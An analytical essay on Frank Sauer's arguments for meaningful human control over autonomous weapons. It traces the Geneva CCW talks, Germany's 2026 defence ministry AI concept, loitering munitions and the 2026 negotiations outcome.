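Because both earlier campaigns succeeded, the comparison can show what the campaign against killer robots lacks but not which of the missing things matters most, as the authors acknowledge. Horowitz and Macdonald (2017), in *Will Killer Robots Be Banned?*, had already compared the campaign with the one against landmines and found many of the same differences. They thought the most important difference might be that major armies no longer needed mines, whereas autonomy could prove very useful. If they are right,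 improving the campaign's message will not achieve much.

Majority voting has a similar problem, because a vote might adopt a text over Russia's objections, but a CCW protocol binds only the states that accept it. This matters more to Sauer than it did to opponents of landmines, because his argument about accidental war concerns the major powers, and a treaty without them would leave their swarms as dangerous as before. Rosert and Sauer note that the landmine treaty changed the behaviour even of states that never joined. Its influence has since weakened. Five European countries left the treaty in 2025 and 2026, citing national security, and armies have used mines widely in recent conflicts, according to *Advancing Humanitarian Disarmament* (2026), from Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic.

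### What the duty would require

Older arms control agreements defined an object and then counted it. The treaty on conventional forces in Europe did this with military hardware, and American and Soviet negotiators agreed on rules for counting nuclear arms. Sauer argues that nobody can list and count a function in this way. The British Brimstone anti-tank missile, which Amoroso and colleagues describe, is an example of the difficulty. In one mode, a human picks the target and a laser guides the missile to it. In another, the missile searches an area for armoured vehicles and chooses one itself. A list of banned weapons would be wrong about one of these modes whether it included Brimstone or left it out.

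Sauer therefore wants a rule about how people and machines divide the work in an attack, especially in selecting and engaging the target. He distinguishes control by design from control in use, a distinction he takes from the International Panel on the Regulation of Autonomous Weapons (iPRAW), of which he was a member. Germany had convened the panel to advise the Geneva talks, and the panel published a report on human control in 2019. Control by design requires engineers to build a weapon that its operators can understand and direct, for example by giving it a clear display. Sauer suggests minimum standards for this. Control in use consists of the tactics and procedures that keep a person responsible during an operation. These have to vary with the target, the surroundings and the length of the mission, so he rejects a single standard for all weapons.

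Sauer's example of light control is a frigate under missile attack. Its defences may select and engage targets by themselves and still count as under human control, provided they fire only at incoming anti-ship missiles, the crew switches on the autonomous mode only briefly, and the ship is on the open sea with little else around. His example of strict control is a tank in a city with a gun that uses AI to aim faster. A human must trigger each shell and know enough about the situation to make an informed decision.

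A drone that circles over a town for hours looking for armed men would fail this test. Its targets are people, civilians live among them, and the officer who launches it cannot know whom it will find hours later. Someone would have to examine each target and order each attack to comply with the duty, and the drone would then no longer be autonomous in its critical functions. The duty therefore amounts to a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, and states that oppose a ban will probably notice this.

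The rule partly explains when killing counts as a human decision, but how much knowledge is "enough" remains a matter of judgment. The rule also raises awkward questions about older weapons, because a duty that covers all use of force would have to apply to them too. An artillery crew firing at a distant part of a city may know less about the people there than a drone operator does.

### Why the Geneva talks were slow

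The talks were informal until the Group of Governmental Experts took over in 2017. In 2019 states adopted eleven guiding principles, including that humans must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons. Germany's foreign ministry called this "an important milestone", while campaigners complained that progress was too slow. That year, states also asked the group for a specific result for the first time, "aspects of the normative and operational framework", but the pandemic disrupted its meetings. Prem, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems*, notes that 2022 did not bring the hoped-for breakthrough and that the principles remained the only international agreement on the subject.

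Sauer had already called the search for a definition of LAWS an excuse for delay, and he thinks it took up the first two or three years of the talks. He gives as much weight to the military value of autonomy. Blinding lasers were niche weapons, and armies could partly replace landmines and cluster munitions with other weapons, but he sees no substitute for autonomy. The United States wanted to keep exploring lawful uses, and India hoped to catch up with more advanced armies. Relations between the major powers were also poor. Sauer wrote of an "arms control winter", in which the treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles had already ended and others were in trouble.

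Sauer nevertheless called regulation "feasible" and proposed three steps. States would first agree on common language, including the principle that humans must control weapons. They would then study particular weapons and situations together, and finally draw up rules that vary with the circumstances. He thought the first step was already under way because both the United States and the Red Cross had adopted the functional view of autonomy.

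He also expected public pressure. In surveys that the campaign published, opposition to autonomous weapons rose from 56 percent in 2016 to 61 percent in 2018, and it was 52 percent in the United States, 59 percent in China and 60 percent in Russia. But people in China and Russia have few ways to influence policy. Sauer's appeal to the major powers' own interests is a stronger argument. Chinese thinkers already worried about a "battlefield singularity", the point at which combat becomes too fast for the human mind. Fear of shared dangers had also helped bring about earlier agreements on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons.

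Sauer foresaw no breakthrough in Geneva while Trump, Xi and Putin were in power. He thought that even if the CCW completed all three steps, it would probably produce only a political declaration or a list of good practices. The binding treaty might have to come from somewhere else.

### Is the standard too vague, and can anyone check it?

Horowitz and Macdonald object that states that cannot agree on what an autonomous weapon is will also disagree about what "meaningful" human control is. Sauer can answer, as he did about dignity, that the law of war is full of vague terms, and he has at least named the factors that determine what counts as meaningful. But governments can also support a vague phrase without changing anything. Amoroso and colleagues complain that Britain promised human control over its weapons without saying what kind, and that keeping a "human in the loop" could mean only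 that someone presses a button to activate the machine. The five levels are more precise, so a treaty that included them would be much harder to evade, though probably also much harder to negotiate.

Verification is a more serious difficulty. Sauer concedes that nobody can tell from the outside how much a weapon depends on a human. Inspectors might examine displays, manuals and training, but an army could change the software after they left. Many rules of war work without inspections, and courts can judge an attack afterwards, which may be enough to protect civilians or human dignity. But this does little to ease the security dilemma that led Sauer to demand international rules, because a state will not trust a promise it cannot check.

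Others doubt that effective human control is possible. In *“Meaningful Human Control” and Complex Human-Machine Assemblages*, Hälterlein and Weber examined a demonstration display for the Future Combat Air System, a European project to build a new fighter jet and accompanying drones. They found that operators could not trace how the system reached its results and tended to follow its recommendations. They conclude that effective human control is feasible only if armies give up the speed that automation brings.

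Sauer accepts that condition, since he wants armies to give up some speed and considers a rushed veto worthless. The criticism does count against level 3, where a human approves whatever the software has selected. It also exposes a gap in his rule, which concentrates on the last steps of the targeting cycle. In his 2021 article, Sauer expressly leaves the earlier steps aside. But if software has found and ranked the targets, the person who makes the final decision may see only what the software shows. The International Human Rights Clinic lists Israel's use of such decision-support systems in Gaza among its concerns and says that weapons using them have caused civilian casualties.

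### How campaigners changed their demands

Campaigners can fairly object that they never asked only for a ban. According to an article in The Cipher Brief, the campaign had urged countries since its launch in April 2013 to affirm the need for meaningful human control by prohibiting fully autonomous weapons. Rosert and Sauer acknowledge that by late 2019 the campaign had begun to include a positive duty in its treaty proposals. In 2020 Human Rights Watch, a leading member of the campaign, wanted a treaty that would require meaningful human control and ban weapons that operate without it. This combination keeps a slogan the public understands, but states would still have to decide which weapons the ban covers.

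Rosert and Sauer wanted campaigners to put less emphasis on the plight of civilians. The International Human Rights Clinic, after interviewing fourteen campaigners, instead advised the movement in May 2026 to keep its focus on human suffering and add arguments about national security. The clinic agrees with Rosert and Sauer that the consensus rule is an obstacle, and accuses Russia of abusing it to block progress in the CCW.

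Supporters of a treaty also turned to the UN General Assembly, which held its first informal consultations on autonomous weapons in May 2025. Opposition from some states prevented a second round in 2026. In December 2025, however, the Assembly adopted a resolution on the subject by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions. Support had clearly grown since 2020, although voting for this text committed a state to much less than a ban would. The resolution called on CCW members to complete their discussions "with a view to future negotiations", which left the next step to the CCW, where decisions still require consensus.

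## What has Sauer said about Germany, Ukraine and the Geneva talks since 2022?

Since 2022 Sauer has pressed Germany to write its own rules for autonomy in weapons rather than wait for a treaty. That year he and Vanessa Vohs published an article titled "Germany Needs a National Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems". In his 2023 essay *Drei Thesen* ("three theses"), he wrote that even before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, nobody could still expect a consensus in Geneva. He also thought it very unlikely that the permanent members of the Security Council would soon accept common limits. He concluded that Germany should bind itself first, so that it could argue more credibly for an international agreement.

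Germany's governing parties had rejected weapons outside human control in three coalition agreements in a row, though only in a sentence or a short passage. The armed forces had no up-to-date official document explaining what this meant in practice. The Pentagon had had a directive since 2012 and was revising it, and France had adopted the report of an ethics commission that its defence ministry had set up. Sauer thought the lack of such a document weakened Germany's influence in Geneva and made it harder to talk to citizens whose worries were partly well founded. It also caused problems with allies, who need common standards to develop, test and certify weapons together.

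One such weapon was the Future Combat Air System (FCAS), the fighter jet and drones that Germany planned with France and Spain. Dahlmann, Hoffberger-Pippan and Wachs (2021) warned that the lack of agreed rules on human control affected the project. Sauer has taken part in a group on the responsible use of technology in FCAS, and the FCAS forum's website hosts his 2018 paper on AI in the Bundeswehr.

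The directive Sauer proposed in 2023 would require meaningful human control over all the Bundeswehr's weapons. It would rule out weapons that cannot ensure such control and those aimed solely at people, for example by recognising faces, body heat or gait. A person must be able to foresee a weapon's effects and manage them at any time, and the effects must be traceable to that person. Sauer stressed that this does not mean remote control. Officers would then turn the directive into procedures for each setting, "from the frigate to the infantry platoon".

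Sauer's boldest claim is that none of this would put Germany at a military disadvantage. He argues that the Bundeswehr would not use autonomous anti-personnel weapons anyway and could still use autonomy against military objects, so it would matter little that other countries accept no limits. His argument is convincing for a frigate that shoots down missiles but less convincing for infantry. Sauer writes that soldiers who use a loitering munition in a town must select and engage the target themselves. An enemy without such a rule could keep attacking after jamming cut its radio links.

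Sauer answers that soldiers have their own reasons not to trust autonomous weapons. In 2022, self-driving cars still ran stop signs altered with a little reflective tape, and advanced image recognition could mistake a turtle for a rifle or a school bus for a snowplough. A clever opponent could fool an expensive weapon cheaply, and a weapon that misidentified its target might attack its own side. This was a good reason for caution when he wrote it, but it gets weaker as the software improves.

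### What the ministry's concept requires

In November 2025, Table.Briefings' *AI in weapon systems* (2025) reported that the defence ministry planned to present an AI concept by the end of the year, which would clarify how far weapons may operate without human control. The concept, numbered K-9000/102, did not take effect until 9 April 2026, and Table.Briefings' *AI guidelines* (2026) reported its contents at the end of May. BMVg's *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), the public version, covers everything from office software to weapons. Its stated aim is to enable responsible use of AI without substantially restricting or delaying it.

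The concept adopts a position that Germany shares with France. Both hold that people control a weapon with autonomous functions if they meet a list of conditions:

- They have suitable training and understand how the weapon works, what effects it has and how its surroundings influence it.
- They can assess and monitor its reliability, and have tested and certified it.
- They set its rules of engagement and a precise frame for each mission, including the goal, the types of target, the duration and the area.
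- They review its legality before introducing it, as the Geneva Conventions' first additional protocol requires.
- They take responsibility for the decision to use it, and for any violations of humanitarian law, within a chain of command.

Much of this matches what Sauer had asked for. Understanding and testing are part of what he calls control by design, and the limits on targets, time and area are part of control in use. But the list leaves out his demand that Germany renounce weapons aimed solely at people, and it allows people to specify "types" of target. A commander could meet its requirements by setting a weapon to search a particular valley for one kind of vehicle for an hour, without knowing which vehicle it would hit.

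The concept distinguishes fairly openly between human control and human interaction. It calls for people to take part in selecting and engaging targets whenever possible, but does not strictly require this for every use of a weapon. How much they need to be involved depends on the situation, and may be less in air combat or at sea, far from civilians, than in a city. Sauer has reasoned the same way since 2021.

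This rule does more to protect civilians than to prevent an accidental war. Sauer and Altmann feared such a war between two swarms, and it would most likely begin in the air or at sea, where the ministry may require the least of its officers. Because of this risk of escalation, Sauer wrote in his 2023 essay that Germany should avoid speeding up all its operations to machine pace. The ministry's conditions for human control do not limit speed in this way, although an officer could use the limits on duration and area for the same purpose.

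The ministry's definition of LAWS is much further from Sauer's thinking. It covers only weapons whose main purpose is to use lethal force exclusively against people. The weapon must also, "without any human influence and control", perceive its surroundings and its own condition, assess the situation, decide, act rationally, evaluate the result and learn from it. Hardly any weapon would meet all these criteria. The definition excludes Patriot, because it shoots at missiles, and would exclude a drone that targeted both soldiers and trucks. It would even exclude a drone that targeted only soldiers if the drone learned nothing from the attack.

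Sauer had rejected this approach three years earlier. He wrote that lists of criteria such as lethality or the ability to decide and learn had never been useful, because regulators cannot apply them in practice. He added that a network of sensors and weapons, rather than a single machine, might perform the autonomous functions.

With such a narrow definition, Germany gives up very little by supporting a ban on LAWS. The definition is less harmful inside the Bundeswehr, because the ministry applies its conditions for human control to weapons with autonomous functions in general. In the concept, the ministry therefore uses a category of weapon to explain what Germany opposes, but something close to the functional view to instruct its own soldiers.

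### "Bye bye, human in the loop"

In July 2026 Sauer welcomed new rules for weapon autonomy in two articles. The headline of the first, in a briefing service of the newspaper *Tagesspiegel*, began "Endlich!" ("finally") and described the rules as up-to-date. A day later he and Vohs published "Bye bye, human in the loop: (Finally) new rules for weapon autonomy" in the journal *Internationale Politik*. The rules are most likely those in K-9000/102, which had become known seven weeks earlier. In 2023 Sauer had complained that Germany lacked an "up-to-date, binding, official" strategy, and the *Tagesspiegel* headline repeats the word "up-to-date".

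The farewell in the second title also fits the concept, because the ministry no longer always requires a human "in the loop", meaning one who has to act before each attack. Sauer's 2018 task force had already found the phrase too loose, and in 2023 he wrote that people can control a frigate's defences without constantly intervening. He therefore had reason to prefer a rule about what people must understand and decide. His earlier work also gives him reason to object to the definition of LAWS and to the lack of a renunciation of weapons that target people.

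In *Autonome Waffen*, an article for the investigative newsroom CORRECTIV, Eckert (2026) saw the same change as a loosening. He compared the concept with the government's 2020 statement to parliament that a human must decide on, control and take responsibility for the use of a weapon. He reads the new text as allowing weapons to act by themselves as long as a person takes part somewhere in the chain, and says nobody has specified where. When he asked the ministry which steps of an attack a human must decide, it declined to give a general answer but insisted that the decision to use military force remains with people.

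The ministry gave Eckert two examples. In one, a ship's defences fight off incoming missiles, drones or attack boats by themselves once a human has released them. This is similar to Sauer's frigate example, but his frigate fires only at missiles, and attack boats may have crews. Sauer could extend his self-defence exception to such boats, but the exception depends on an emergency, not on the type of target.

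The ministry's other example is suppressive fire, which forces an enemy to take cover. It said a weapon could direct such fire at enemy positions without further human interaction in order to rescue isolated soldiers. Whether this meets Sauer's standard depends on who finds the positions. If an officer has identified them and the machine only keeps firing, a person has selected the target, much as with artillery. If the machine finds the positions by itself, it is choosing where to shoot at people, and Sauer's dignity argument applies fully.

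But Sauer's proposed directive might not stop the second version. It rules out weapons aimed "exclusively" at people using features such as body heat or gait. A weapon that searches for muzzle flashes or sandbags doesn't detect any human feature, even though there are people behind them. Whether it was allowed would depend on the general duty of human control, and therefore on how much an officer must know.

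This vagueness worries people who share Sauer's wish for international rules. Marxsen (2026) writes in *Die Grenzen der Automatisierung im Krieg* that human control still needs to be defined more precisely, and urges Germany to work hard for international regulation. In December 2026 the Social Democrat Ralf Stegner called for clearer rules on the Bundeswehr's autonomous weapons (*Stegner fordert klarere Regeln für KI-Waffen*, 2026). The Bundeswehr (2026) tells the public that people will continue to make the important decisions, which is compatible with the concept only because the concept leaves open which decisions are important.

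### Drones that lose contact, and mines that never had it

Russia's war against Ukraine has made loitering munitions an everyday weapon. Both armies jam each other's radio links, which gives them a strong reason to let software finish an attack after the operator has lost contact. Sauer summed up this development in the headline of a May 2026 newspaper article, which said that war had become faster and deadlier. In his view, armies need a rule for using such weapons, but he has not concluded that they should do without them.

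The Bundeswehr faces the same problem. In November 2026 its brigade in Lithuania was testing the HX-2, a loitering munition from the German company Helsing. *Bundestags-Studie zu autonomen Waffen* (Wiegold, 2026) reports that a human supervises how such munitions acquire and assign targets, but that the software does much of this itself and the operator only confirms its steps. If the enemy jams the connection, the munition can fly the final approach by itself. The ministry promised parliament in 2020 that the crews of armed drones could break off an attack at any time, which nobody can do once a munition has lost its connection.

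The Bundestag's research service had just examined such cases in *Menschliche Kontrolle beim Einsatz letaler autonomer Waffensysteme* (2026), a study for a member of parliament. According to the study, as quoted by Wiegold, the loss of contact does not by itself make human control meaningless. The study describes demands that in this situation the weapon attack only a specific target that someone identified beforehand, and not anything that fits a general profile. It also describes demands that the area and time in which the weapon acts alone be extremely small, and that it switch itself off or return when it exceeds them.

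Some media reported the study as a warning against the Bundeswehr's new munitions. Sauer told Wiegold that it showed the opposite, and that loitering munitions raise no control problem when used correctly. Wiegold, who discloses that he co-hosts a podcast with Sauer, notes that the study is about autonomous weapons in general, so Sauer was applying its criteria to the munitions himself.

He is right if "correctly" means that an operator has chosen the particular target before the link breaks. The munition is then like a missile that nobody can recall after launch. This condition is stricter than the ministry's list, under which specifying a type of target is enough. It also doesn't solve the old problem of operators confirming whatever the software proposes, since a soldier under fire will have little time to question it.

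The study supports Sauer less on the law. It concludes that existing law does not specify which decisions a human must take part in, and that how much human intervention is needed depends mainly on how well the weapon performs. Better weapons would therefore need less supervision, the weakness Sauer and Rosert had seen in purely legal arguments.

In October 2024 Sauer discussed mines in "An Ethical Mine Field?", an article for the American website War on the Rocks on weapon autonomy in counter-mobility, the use of obstacles to slow an enemy's advance. Mines are an awkward case for the functional view, because a mine also attacks without a person choosing the victim. In his 2023 essay, Sauer traces the wish to keep weapons under human control back to the ban on unanchored sea mines in the early twentieth century.

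The limits in that essay would rule out a mine that reacts only to people. They could permit one that recognises tanks if soldiers know where it lies, can foresee what it will attack and can switch it off. The last two conditions are hard to meet for a weapon that may stay in the ground for months while civilians return to the area. They are easier to meet for a loitering munition because its battery soon runs out.

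### Has his position changed?

Sauer's tone has changed more than his standard. In 2016 he wanted to ban autonomous weapons before anyone had them, and in 2026 he greeted rules for using them with "finally". The decisive change in his standard came between 2018 and 2021. He had required a human to approve each target, with an exception for certain defensive systems, but he moved to a duty that varies with the circumstances. This permits more, above all at sea and against objects. His standard has changed little since, and a loitering munition whose operator has approved the target would have met even the 2018 requirement.

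Sauer has stretched the standard on one point. The 2023 essay says that a person must be able to manage a weapon's effects "at any time", which is impossible once the operator loses the link to it. Sauer can reply that the operator manages the effects in advance by fixing the target, the area and the time. That reading is reasonable for a flight of a few minutes, but less so the longer and farther a munition can fly alone. The time and distance limits that officers write into their procedures will therefore matter more than the wording of the concept.

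### Geneva in 2026

The second step in Sauer's plan was for Germany to use its national rules to win support abroad. The ministry's concept commits Germany to working with France towards a framework in which all CCW members accept conditions for human control. Eckert reported that Germany also argued during the negotiations that a human need not have permanent direct control of a weapon. Sauer would agree with that on technical grounds. But Germany may find it harder to gain the credibility he hoped for if it asks other countries to accept limits while giving itself more freedom to act.

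The Group of Governmental Experts met for the last time under its mandate from 31 August to 4 September 2026. After negotiating through the night, the treaty's 128 members agreed by consensus on a non-binding text on LAWS. Fersen (2026), in *Deutschland lässt sich die Tür bei letalen autonomen Waffensystemen offen*, writes that the United States and Russia pushed for softer wording until the end. Washington above all wanted latitude in how people exercise their judgement. Nicole van Rooijen, director of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, told Reuters that the last hours had considerably diluted three years of work, including the definition of an autonomous weapon and the safeguards for civilians.

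The text could still have led to treaty negotiations if the CCW's Review Conference had opened them in November. Russia blocked the conference's agenda on the first day. On Saturday 21 November, after the talks had overrun, it rejected the word "negotiate" in the final report, according to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026). States agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without settling what it should contain or whether it would be binding. *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (Associated Press, 2026) called this a softened agreement to extend the discussions for two years, and *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that they will run until 2028.

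Wiegold wrote that the planned negotiations had failed. This is true of a treaty, but the talks continue and a binding protocol is still possible in theory. The result is close to the weak outcome Sauer expected in 2021. It also supports his and Rosert's complaint about the consensus rule, because one state's objection to a single word stopped the others from opening negotiations.

The General Assembly, which votes by majority, offers a way around this rule. Besides its December 2025 resolution on autonomous weapons, it adopted resolutions on military AI in general in 2024 and 2025, and the BMVg lists both among the initiatives in which Germany takes part. In 2020 Sauer and Rosert thought it was too early to leave the CCW because the move lacked supporters and a leading state. Support is a smaller obstacle now that 164 states have voted for the December resolution. A leading state is still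 necessary, and Germany's concept expresses the hope that a framework on human control will come from the CCW.
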